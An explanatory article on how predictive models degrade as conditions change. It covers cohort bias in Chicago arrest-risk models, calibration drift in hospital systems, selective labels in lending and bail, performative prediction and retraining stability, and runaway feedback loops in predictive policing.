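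Reddy and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on hidden variables, for why models that use all features do well. In the earlier example of borrowers who work in tourism, a lender that doesn't record industry could still correct for part of the drift by using features correlated with industry, such as a seaside address or an application made in spring. These features serve as proxies for a cause of default that the lender hasn't recorded, though they don't cause default themselves. In one experiment, they trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data, on Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features. Accuracy in the new setting was 69.9% with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. Invariant risk minimisation scored between 61% and 65%.

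These tests moved models between places or groups of people. Madaan and colleagues have tested such methods over time.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies a more favourable situation, in which the developer also has a few labelled cases from the new setting. Its example is a model that predicts skin cancer and moves to a population with a different range of skin tones. The developer drops one symptom because it looks different on different skin. Another symptom may or may not be affected. If it is unaffected, a model that uses it along with the causes of the disease will probably beat one that uses the causes alone. The developer can train both models on the large old data set and use the new cases only to choose between them.

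How many new cases this takes depends on the gap between the models' errors in the new setting. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that a careful selection method needs a number of new cases roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate models, divided by the gap. The proof assumes a large old data set and limited change in the mix of feature values. They also prove that with fewer cases no method can reliably match the better model. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so partial causal knowledge is most useful after a large change. The simpler method of picking the model with the lower error on the new cases may require a number that grows with the square of 1/gap. For two models with a gap of 0.05, ignoring constant factors, the careful method needs about 20 new cases and the simpler one may need about 400.

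## How well do models hold up as they age?

A model can become less accurate over time even in the city where it was trained. American courts use risk assessment instruments, which score people on how likely they are to miss a court date or commit another offence. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, built similar models from the histories of Chicagoans born between 1979 and 1988 and applied them to Chicagoans born in the mid-1990s. One model overpredicted arrest rates by 56% and another by 89%.

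### Two generations of Chicago children

The data come from a project that began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of Chicago children, from newborns to 18-year-olds. Researchers assessed the families at home in three rounds, about two and a half years apart, and recorded details of the child, the household and the neighbourhood. Between 2011 and 2013 they re-interviewed a random sample of the participants. They then matched these 1,057 people by name and date of birth to Illinois arrest records running to 2020.

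Montana and colleagues trained models on the older group to predict whether police would arrest a person at least once between the ages of 17 and 24. They used two sets of features. The "classic" set has six that criminologists have long linked to crime: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. The full set has 35, including measures of aggression and anxiety, household income and neighbourhood crime. The main results use logistic regression for the classic set and lasso regression, which shrinks feature weights to prevent overfitting, for the full set. Random forests and another form of regression gave similar results.

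The study measured most features at about the same ages in both groups and took all arrests from the same state's records, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of growing up in different years.

| Model | Applied to | AUC | Calibration slope | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, 6 features | Older group | 0.726 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Classic, 6 features | Younger group | 0.669 | 0.53 | 89% |
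| Full, 35 features | Older group | 0.730 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Full, 35 features | Younger group | 0.712 | 0.64 | 56% |

Montana and colleagues fitted a straight line through zero relating actual arrests to predicted probabilities, so their calibration slope measures the level of risk directly. In the Swedish heart-attack study, by contrast, a slope below 1 meant that predictions were too extreme. Here, a slope of 0.53 means that the actual arrest rate was on average 53% of the predicted rate. Where the classic model predicted a 40% chance of arrest, about 21% of the younger group were arrested. Predicted rates were therefore on average 1/0.53, or 1.89, times the actual rates, which is the 89% overprediction.

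AUC fell much less, and for the full model it hardly fell at all. The younger group had only about 350 members, judging by the proportions in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021), an earlier study of the same people. The standard error of an AUC from a group that size is roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the fall for either model could be due to chance, but the overprediction is too large to be. Anyone who checked only AUC could have concluded that the full model still worked.

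The models did not rank the younger group in quite the right order either. Montana and colleagues trained a second set of models on the younger group, tested them on people held out from training, and compared how the old and new models ranked the same people. On average, 53% of the people the old model placed in the top quarter of risk were also in the new model's top quarter, with a range of 44% to 64% across eight combinations of method and features. Two unrelated rankings would share 25%.

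They attribute the mismatch to the change between generations, because different models trained on the older group agreed with one another on 65% to 98% of that group's top quarter. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of time, because models trained on the same people share the same sampling noise, while a model trained on 350 other people has different noise. A fairer benchmark would be two models trained on separate halves of one generation, which would also disagree to some extent. The 53% therefore reflects both real change and noise, but the error in the level of risk doesn't depend on a second model.

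### Race and earlier arrests

Much of the research on bias in risk scores concerns race, so Montana and colleagues repeated the analysis within three groups. The table gives the calibration slopes.

| Group | People | Classic model, older | Classic model, younger | Full model, older | Full model, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and other | 242 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Black | 386 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
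| Latino | 424 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 0.62 |

The models were well calibrated for every group in the older generation and overpredicted for every group in the younger one. A tool could therefore pass a test for racial bias when a court adopts it and later overpredict for every group. The consequences could still be unequal, because if a court detains people above a fixed score, inflated predictions can push more people above the cutoff in a group with higher scores. The overprediction was proportionally smallest for Black participants, but each group had too few young people to tell whether that difference is real.

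The models overpredicted arrests even among people at high risk, including those whose self-control was far below average and the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk. This suggests that the fall in arrests was not limited to people who were never likely to have many. Adding a feature for any arrest at 17 or 18, and predicting arrests from 19 to 24, reduced the overprediction only to 67% for the classic model and 35% for the full one.

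Courts usually predict over a shorter period than seven years and rely more on criminal records. Montana and colleagues therefore also predicted arrests at ages 22 to 24 using five years of arrest history, and tried a version that included juvenile arrests from age 10. The results were similar.

### Why lowering every prediction is not enough

The simplest repair would be to lower every prediction by the same proportion. In a logistic regression, each feature adds its coefficient times its value to the logarithm of the odds of arrest. The intercept is the logarithm of the odds when every feature is zero. Montana and colleagues fitted the classic model separately to each generation and compared the coefficients. Standard errors are in brackets.

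| Term | Older group | Younger group | P-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.770 (0.094) | −1.696 (0.169) | below 0.001 |
| Caregiver is a first-generation immigrant | −0.498 (0.153) | 0.453 (0.231) | 0.001 |
| Caregiver divorced, separated or widowed | −0.097 (0.100) | 0.453 (0.149) | 0.002 |
| Caregiver single | 0.162 (0.100) | 0.675 (0.160) | 0.007 |
| Family poverty | 0.209 (0.092) | −0.112 (0.154) | 0.074 |
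| Latino | 0.427 (0.158) | −0.061 (0.224) | 0.075 |
| Male | 0.651 (0.092) | 0.615 (0.152) | 0.841 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.325 (0.143) | 0.881 |

The fall in the intercept multiplies everyone's odds of arrest by 0.40. For someone whose other terms sum to zero, the chance of arrest drops from 32% to 16%. If nothing else had changed, this would be label shift, and a single factor would correct every prediction, as it did for the lender whose default rate doubled.

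Four other coefficients changed sign. For example, the model trained on the older generation lowers a teenager's predicted risk if their caregiver immigrated, while the model trained on the younger generation raises it. Multiplying everyone's odds by 0.40 cannot fix this because it doesn't change how people rank. If two teenagers differed only in whether their caregiver immigrated, the corrected old model would still wrongly rank the one whose caregiver immigrated as lower risk.

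Only one of the reversals, for immigrant caregivers, has a coefficient that differs from zero at the 5% level in both generations, and in the younger one it barely does (P = 0.049). The effect of poverty may have disappeared rather than reversed. The coefficient for divorced, separated or widowed caregivers was close to zero in the older generation and clearly positive in the younger one. Which coefficients change also depends on the other features in the model. Taken together, however, the changes are hard to attribute to chance. Three of the ten feature coefficients in the full comparison differ between the generations with a P-value below 0.01, which chance alone would produce in about one in a hundred comparisons.

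The coefficients for sex and self-control hardly moved, so some learned correlations did last. But the level of risk can change even when a coefficient is stable. The sociologist Robert Sampson, who co-wrote the study, told the Harvard Gazette (*New factor in predicting who becomes criminal*, 2026) that children with high self-control in the older group had the same arrest rate at 20 as children with low self-control in the youngest. Within each generation, low self-control still went with more arrests. A tool that treated a given self-control score as a fixed level of risk would have been wrong about children with high and low self-control alike.

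### What changed in Chicago

Differences in the usual risk factors do not fully explain why the younger generation had fewer arrests. Neil and colleagues sorted the same 1,057 people into three groups by arrest history. The low group had almost no arrests, and people in the high group had more than one a year at the peak age. The low group contained 88% of the younger generation and 74% of the older one. The gap between the generations grew after adjustment for self-control, family poverty, sex, race and immigrant generation. In the terms used for the lender, this is concept drift, since people with the same recorded features had a different chance of arrest depending on their generation.

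The clearest change was in the middle group, whose members had occasional arrests in their late teens and twenties. That group shrank from 21% of the older generation to 8.6% of the younger. The high group shrank much less, from 4.9% to 3.7%, and before adjustment that difference could be due to chance.

Arrests depend on both people's behaviour and policing. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of these data that attributed the difference between generations about equally to the two. Drug enforcement is the obvious candidate for the change in policing. Sampson told the Harvard Gazette that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 70% between 1995 and 2021 while drug use stayed flat, though a 2026 essay by Sampson puts the fall at 90% by 2020. Yet when Montana and colleagues left drug arrests out of the outcome, the overprediction stayed almost the same. Adding the poverty rate, racial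 make-up and home ownership of each child's neighbourhood at ages 9, 13 and 17 did not reduce it either. The data did not include the features that would have captured the change.

### The argument over absolute risk

Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan published a comment on the study in the same journal in 2023 (Ludwig, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2025). Ludwig directs the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which helped build New York City's current pretrial tool.

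Many tools sort people into risk tiers, and they can rank people correctly even when every probability is too high. Montana and colleagues argue that the probabilities still matter to a court, because the consequences of a mistake depend on how likely the outcome actually is. A tool can pick out the riskiest people in a group even if none of them poses much risk. Hospitals face the same issue with scores that predict death in intensive care, since a doctor considering withdrawing life support needs to know the patient's chance of survival rather than the patient's rank in the ward.

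Suppose a court detains the riskiest quarter of defendants. If everyone's true risk halves, the ranking stays the same and the court will detain the same people as before, even though they now pose half the risk. If the court instead detains everyone above a predicted risk of 40%, the old classic model will lead it to detain people whose actual risk is 21%. In either case, the court would notice the change only if it checked predictions against later outcomes.

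Sampson made the point again in a 2026 essay for the policy magazine Vital City, putting the overprediction at more than 50% and arguing that absolute risk matters most, as in medicine. Sampson's *Marked by Time*, a summary of the book with that title, adds that a tool can rank people correctly and still exaggerate how risky they are. The essay argues that updating the tools is not enough unless their builders also model how risk factors change in meaning from one generation to the next. It does not call for courts to abandon prediction, because judges have biases too.

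Human judgement can go out of date in the same way. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* gives the example of a clinician who relies on years of experience and has missed a change in who commits violent crime. The Chicago data can't show whether a judge in 2015 would have overestimated the younger generation's risk more or less than the model did. So they support updating the tools but do not show that courts would do better without them.

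The study's participants and period limit how far it applies to real courts. The participants were a sample of Chicago's children, most of whom had few or no arrests, while courts score defendants. Montana and colleagues call a study of defendants an important next step. The direction of the error also depends on the period. Arrests in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds in the major categories from the 1990s, but many of those trends have since levelled off or reversed. A model trained on the mid-1990s generation could underpredict for a later generation.

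New York City's Criminal Justice Agency developed a tool in 2003 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, and judges received its scores without an update until 2020. According to the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, researchers working on a replacement found that one of the tool's questions, whether the defendant expected someone to come to the arraignment, predicted nothing. That question may have been useless in 2003 too, and the Chicago study did not test missed court dates, so this is evidence of neglect more than of drift. The replacement drew on more than 1.6 million arrests from 2009 to 2015, so its newest training records were already about five years old when it took over.

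### Flu searches and benchmarks split by time

Google Flu Trends is probably the best-known model that failed after launch. From 2008, Google used the volume of certain searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness, faster than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) could publish the official figure. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13 they were more than double the CDC's figure. A projection from three-week-old CDC data would have been more accurate.

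Montana and colleagues attribute this failure to changes in Google's search algorithm. Lazer and colleagues considered those changes the most likely cause, since Google kept adjusting its results and suggestions, which affects what people search for next. They also criticised the original method. Its developers chose the search terms from 50 million candidates to fit 1,152 data points, and with so many candidates, some will match flu trends by chance or because they also peak in winter. Such terms were shortcuts from the start. Someone who sees only the later errors cannot tell how much came from overfitting and how much from a change in how people search.

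In a larger comparison, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on each of 32 data sets from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. They measured how the error changed with time since training and found that quality degraded in 91% of cases. In some cases the error grew steadily. In others, a model worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, or its typical error stayed about the same while its worst errors became more common.

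The 91% is the share of cases in which a model degraded, and it doesn't measure how much a typical model lost. A model whose error rises by 1% in a year and one that becomes useless in a month both count as degraded. Most of these data sets also track things such as weather and prices over time, which change continually. The figure is a good reason to expect some ageing, but it doesn't mean that a given credit or hospital model has a 91% chance of having stopped working.

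*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measured how much performance drops over time on five collections of dated examples, which included yearbook portraits, satellite images, news headlines and hospital records. Models were trained on the earlier years, then tested on held-out examples from those years and on examples from later ones. Performance dropped by 20% on average between the two tests, and 13 existing training methods, many designed for changing data, did not reliably prevent the drop.

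Tabular data from industry show a different effect. *TabReD* (Rubachev et al., 2024) collected eight industrial data sets with dated records and compared many models on them under random and time-ordered splits. The ranking of the models changed with the split, as it had for the Canadian ship's fuel data. Simple neural networks and gradient-boosted trees did best, while several more elaborate methods that had led on standard benchmarks lost their advantage.

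### Hospital models after deployment

Benchmarks simulate ageing with archived data. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) instead tracked four models that doctors were using in one large healthcare organisation, over 18 to 24 months. The models, their features and their decision thresholds stayed the same throughout. System A estimated the risk that an inpatient would need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B estimated the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used features from CT and MRI scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions.

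Kopanitsa compared performance at validation, before deployment, with performance in the first six months of use and in the period after that. The calibration slope is the same kind used in the Swedish study, so it can't be read as a percentage of overprediction.

| System | AUC at validation | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
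| A, deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D, imaging | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In Systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while AUC was almost the same as before. A hospital that watched only AUC would have noticed the decline later. Kopanitsa also tried counting the first three or nine months as the early period instead of six. The average slope still fell, by 0.08 with three months and 0.14 with nine, and the average AUC fell by 0.01 and 0.03.

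System D is an exception. Its AUC fell the most, by 0.07, and its calibration slope changed the least. Its AUC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, when the confidence interval for its slope still included 1. Kopanitsa's conclusion that calibration changes earlier and more consistently than ranking is therefore based mainly on the two acute-care systems, and a hospital would need to monitor both calibration and ranking.

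System C came closest to holding up. Its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.82, with overlapping confidence intervals, although its slope drifted to 0.85. It used laboratory panels and past diagnoses in outpatient clinics, where a few hours' delay in a record probably matters less than on an acute ward.

Kopanitsa also found that the loss of calibration was most strongly associated with gaps and delays in the data. In Systems A and B, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of missing inputs was associated with a 0.42 standard deviation fall in the calibration slope for System A and a 0.38 standard deviation fall for System B. Shifts in patients' demographics had almost no association with the slope, at 0.05 and 0.04. In analyses that left out one system at a time, the data indicators explained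 21% to 28% of the variation in performance, and the population indicators explained 5% to 7%.

These are associations from about 20 months of data per system. Missing data and calibration both drifted gradually over the period, and two series that drift together will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Staff responses are another possible explanation. Only systems A and B prompted staff to act, through an escalation list and a real-time alert, and successful action changes the outcomes used to check the predictions. The rate at which staff acknowledged or overrode alerts had little association with calibration, but that is an indirect measure of what they did for the patients.

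Models have also lost calibration over longer periods while still ranking patients well. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients, but they increasingly overpredicted the risk of kidney injury, mainly because the injury became less common. The overprediction stayed small for a random forest and a neural network and grew for the regression models. This drift matters little to a doctor who uses the score only to decide which patients to see first, but it does matter to one who treats everybody above a fixed risk.

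### Drift and plain unpredictability

A poor prediction about a new case does not by itself show that the world has changed. In the Fragile Families Challenge, predictions were poor even though the families used to build and test the models belonged to the same generation. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of this competition, in which 160 research teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The teams had thousands of variables recorded from the child's birth to age nine, in a study of more than 4,000 families, most of whom had a child in a large American city around 2000. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half of the families and scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back.

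Submissions were scored by R², the share of squared error a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone, so a perfect model scores 1. The best submissions reached about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four features chosen by an expert did almost as well. Drift cannot explain these results, because the training and test families came from the same study and the same years. Either the recorded variables leave out most of what matters in a teenager's life, or the outcomes depend partly on chance. A model retrained every month on fresh data would have the same problem.

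The Chicago models also had modest accuracy before any drift. The full model, with 35 features, had an AUC of 0.730 on its own generation, compared with 0.726 for the six classic features. Its AUC fell by 0.018 on the younger generation, much less than the 0.27 gap between its original AUC and a perfect score. Drift harmed the level of the predictions more than their ranking.

The squared error of a prediction can be split in the same way. If a model predicts a probability p for a group of people whose actual rate is q, its expected squared error is

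q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the error that remains even if the model predicts the group's true rate, and the second is the error added by predicting the wrong rate. For younger Chicagoans to whom the classic model gave a 40% chance of arrest, the true rate q is about 21%. The first term is then 0.166 and the second 0.036, so drift accounts for less than a fifth of the total error, 0.202.

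For the older generation, whose actual rate was close to 40%, the average squared error was 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The error was therefore lower for the younger generation, even though the model's predictions for them were almost twice as high as they should have been. Arrest had become rarer, and rare events produce a smaller squared error, so a court that tracked only this average would have seen an improvement.

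## What happens when a model's decisions shape its next data?

The new diagnostic codes and the fall in Chicago's arrests would have happened without a model, but other changes come from the model itself. The decisions people base on its predictions determine which outcomes they later record, and can change the outcomes too. Retraining on newer data, the usual response to drift, then means training on records that the previous model influenced.

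### Outcomes that nobody sees

The lender still refuses all temporary workers, although a new law has made them as safe to lend to as permanent ones. If it retrains only on the loans it has made since the law, it has no data from which to estimate temporary workers' default rate. If it adds those loans to its old files, the model still predicts that 25% of temporary workers will default, because the only ones on file borrowed before the law. Retraining every month would change neither result.

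Outcomes are selective labels if they are recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that hospitals have the same problem, since they learn the final diagnosis only for patients someone chose to test.

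Data shaped by a model's decisions can distort tests of the model as well as its training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit models in which tests on approved applicants systematically misstated the models' accuracy and fairness among all applicants. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail in this situation, even if the records contain every factor behind the decisions. Importance weighting, for example, cannot correct the lender's data, because its new loans include no temporary workers to weight more heavily.

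Bail offers a partial solution because judges differ in strictness. If a lenient judge and a strict one hear similar cases, the lenient judge releases some defendants whom the strict judge would have detained. A researcher can use the model to select the riskiest of the lenient judge's released defendants to detain, until the release rate matches the strict judge's, and then compare how many defendants in each released group failed to return to court. A bank that applies the same threshold at every branch can't make this comparison, because no branch is more lenient than the others.

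Training only on accepted cases can also make a model steadily worse. In an example by Valdrighi and colleagues, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have the feature value −1 and one in ten has +1. The model has a single slope, which can only raise the predicted chance of repayment for +1 and lower it equally for −1. With everyone's outcomes, the best slope is zero, which gives each applicant a 50% chance. A lender that starts with any positive slope accepts only the +1 applicants. They all repay, so retraining pushes the slope as high as it will go, and the predicted chance of repayment for the other nine in ten falls towards zero, even though no applicant's behaviour has changed.

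Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on refused applicants as well as accepted ones. They assign each refused applicant a range for the probability of repayment and train with a loss close to the worst case within that range. The range is based on accepted applicants with similar features and an assumption about how quickly the repayment rate can change as features change. In a simulation of 400 lending rounds with 100,000 applicants each, this method came closer than the competing methods to the model that would have resulted from training on every applicant's outcome. Reusing accepted cases from earlier rounds without such ranges hardly helped.

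The method depends on an assumption about how quickly the rate changes among refused applicants, which a lender with a fixed threshold cannot learn from the applicants it accepts. Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the speed of this change from a small group of applicants accepted at random. The method also treats old outcomes as still valid, so the lender's files from before the law would skew its results.

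### Predictions that change what they predict

Selective labels hide outcomes without changing them, but acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which can influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I apologise", performs the act it names.

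Acting on a prediction can make it wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that directs everyone leaving a concert to the fastest road, which then jams. A model's decisions can also change its input features. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a lending loop in which refused applicants apply elsewhere, each application triggers a credit check, and the checks lower the score that the next lender uses.

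Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the joint distribution of features and outcomes that results when people act on model θ, so every model has a distribution of its own. The performative risk is a model's expected loss on the distribution it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case, with its features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that stability is much easier to check. Checking it requires data from one model in use, whereas checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

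Retraining means finding the model with the lowest loss on D(θ), where θ is the current model, then putting the new one into use and repeating. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model if

ε × β / γ < 1

The sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. This shift is measured as the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a small change in the data can move its lowest point. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If the loss lacks smoothness or strong convexity, or if this ratio reaches 1, retraining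 can fail to converge.

Suppose attendance at an event averages 10 when nobody publishes a forecast, and 10 + 0.5θ when the forecast is θ, because people find the event more attractive if they expect a crowd. The loss is squared error, (y − θ)², so β and γ are both 2 and the condition is that ε is below 1, which holds here because ε is 0.5. Retraining sets each new forecast to the average attendance that followed the last one. The table starts from a forecast of 0 and also shows other strengths of feedback.

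| Feedback | Start | 1st retraining | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | Grows without limit |
| −1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Alternates forever |

With feedback of 0.5, each retraining halves the gap between the forecast and 20. A forecast of 20 is exactly right, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, but the forecast itself has doubled attendance. Someone who checked it against outcomes would find no error and no sign that attendance would otherwise have been 10. With feedback of −0.5, a high forecast keeps people away, and retraining settles at 10/1.5, or about 6.67. That forecast is also correct, but it has reduced attendance by a third.

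In this example the stable forecast is also the optimal one, but the two can differ in ways that matter to people. In a version of a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a natural probability of 60% in one group and 40% in another. Predicting a probability above or below 50% shifts the true probability in the same direction, by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%. The stable model predicts 63.3% and 36.7%, which match the resulting true rates. The optimal model predicts 70% and 30%, and the true rates become 65% and 35%. This model is miscalibrated, but its average squared error is lower (0.230 against 0.232) because its exaggerated predictions push the true rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. A lender that minimised performative risk could similarly gain accuracy by making risky borrowers riskier. Perdomo and colleagues prove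 that stable and optimal models are close when feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved, so the two conflict mainly when feedback is strong.

### When the response is strong or sudden

The convergence theorem requires the data to respond gradually, but a decision threshold makes the response sudden. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no single forecast is stable. Real thresholds produce milder jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of Wisconsin public schools, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help. The likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

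Strong feedback can make a stable model hard to find, even when the response is gradual. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Researchers think a fast method for that problem is unlikely to exist.

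Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They prove that choosing with equal probability among the models produced by any "no-regret" learning method is approximately stable, however people respond to the models. A method has no regret if, over time, its average loss comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. In the threshold example, using forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 equally often gives such a mixture. Half the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0, so the average squared error is 0.26, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed forecast for those outcomes, 0.5. The mixture is nearly stable but predicts no better than a coin toss, so stability alone does not make predictions useful. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to find such mixtures with exponentially fewer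 changes of model, which matters because deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines the part of an outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video whose viewing time also depends on how prominently a platform displays it. If clicks depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, repeated retraining still converges to predictions of quality. But each retraining removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to reduce the influence of the starting model by 90%.

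Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback without switching the forecast off. In the attendance example, the forecasts 0, 10 and 15 are enough. Dividing the second change (5) by the first (10) gives the feedback, 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 10 from 15 gives 10, the level without a forecast, and 10/(1 − 0.5) gives the stable forecast, 20. The calculation assumes that nothing else is changing. If the underlying level rose from 10 to 12 before the second retraining, the forecasts would be 0, 10 and 17. The estimated feedback would then be 0.7 and the calculated stable forecast about 33, but the correct stable forecast is 24.

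When feedback is above 1, Hardt stabilises retraining by penalising large predictions. With an underlying level of 10, feedback of 1.5 and a penalty that halves each new forecast, the forecast settles at 20 and the outcome at 40. Hardt concludes that the penalty preserves the ranking of alternatives but not the absolute numbers. However, this holds only if feedback is equally strong for every alternative. A video with an underlying level of 10 and feedback of 0.5 settles at 20, while one with a level of 8 and feedback of 0.7 settles at about 27. Hardt's equations allow for such differences. In lending, the people with the least money to absorb a higher interest rate may well have the strongest feedback, and the final ranking would then exaggerate how risky they were to begin with.

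Somebody has to vary a model's predictions on purpose to find out whether the model is causing drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that replaces some of the predictions with a fixed pattern that swaps at regular intervals, then checks whether the incoming data follow the swaps. Ordinary drift would not be expected to follow them. On artificial data, the test raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs where the predictions had no effect on the data. An online shop could use this test, but a hospital could hardly do so, because it would have to give some patients arbitrary risk scores.

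### Patrols that return to the same streets

Police forces use predictive systems to decide where to send patrols, and patrols find crime where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this with an urn that holds one ball for every recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the city's only officer to the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes in. The share of red balls is the system's estimate of A's share of crime.

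If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting number of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. The two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Starting from those counts, the split would almost certainly end within about three percentage points of 62 to 38. New patrol data would keep matching the old record even though the two areas had equal crime.

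If the rates differ, the estimate moves towards an extreme. Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%. The correct share for A is 10/21, or 47.6%. If the urn starts exactly there, A's share of new balls is

0.10 × 0.476 / (0.10 × 0.476 + 0.11 × 0.524) = 45.2%

Suppose a predictive policing system divides patrols between two neighborhoods, A and B, according to the crime that earlier patrols recorded in each. If B has a slightly higher crime rate, the difference counts twice, because patrols record more crime per visit in B and also visit it more often. This repeats each time the system divides the patrols, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in this model all patrols eventually go to B.

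The proof describes the limit, which can take very long to reach. If the urn keeps all its balls, A's count grows roughly as B's count to the power 10/11, so B's count would have to reach about 30 billion times its starting value for B's share to rise from 50% to 90%. Old records usually expire, however, which speeds up the process by removing the balanced early data. In simulations using rates estimated for the two Oakland areas, where each ball had a 1% chance of vanishing every day, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the area with more crime, although that area's correct share was 56.7%.

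Residents' reports of crime weaken the loop, because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues derive the long-run split of patrols when the system uses both sources. With equal weight on each source, their formula gives the higher-crime Oakland area 59.9% of patrols, compared with its 56.7% share of crime. For the 10% and 11% areas, it gives B 53.6% of patrols, compared with a 52.4% share of crime. Reports remove most of the distortion in these cases. This assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

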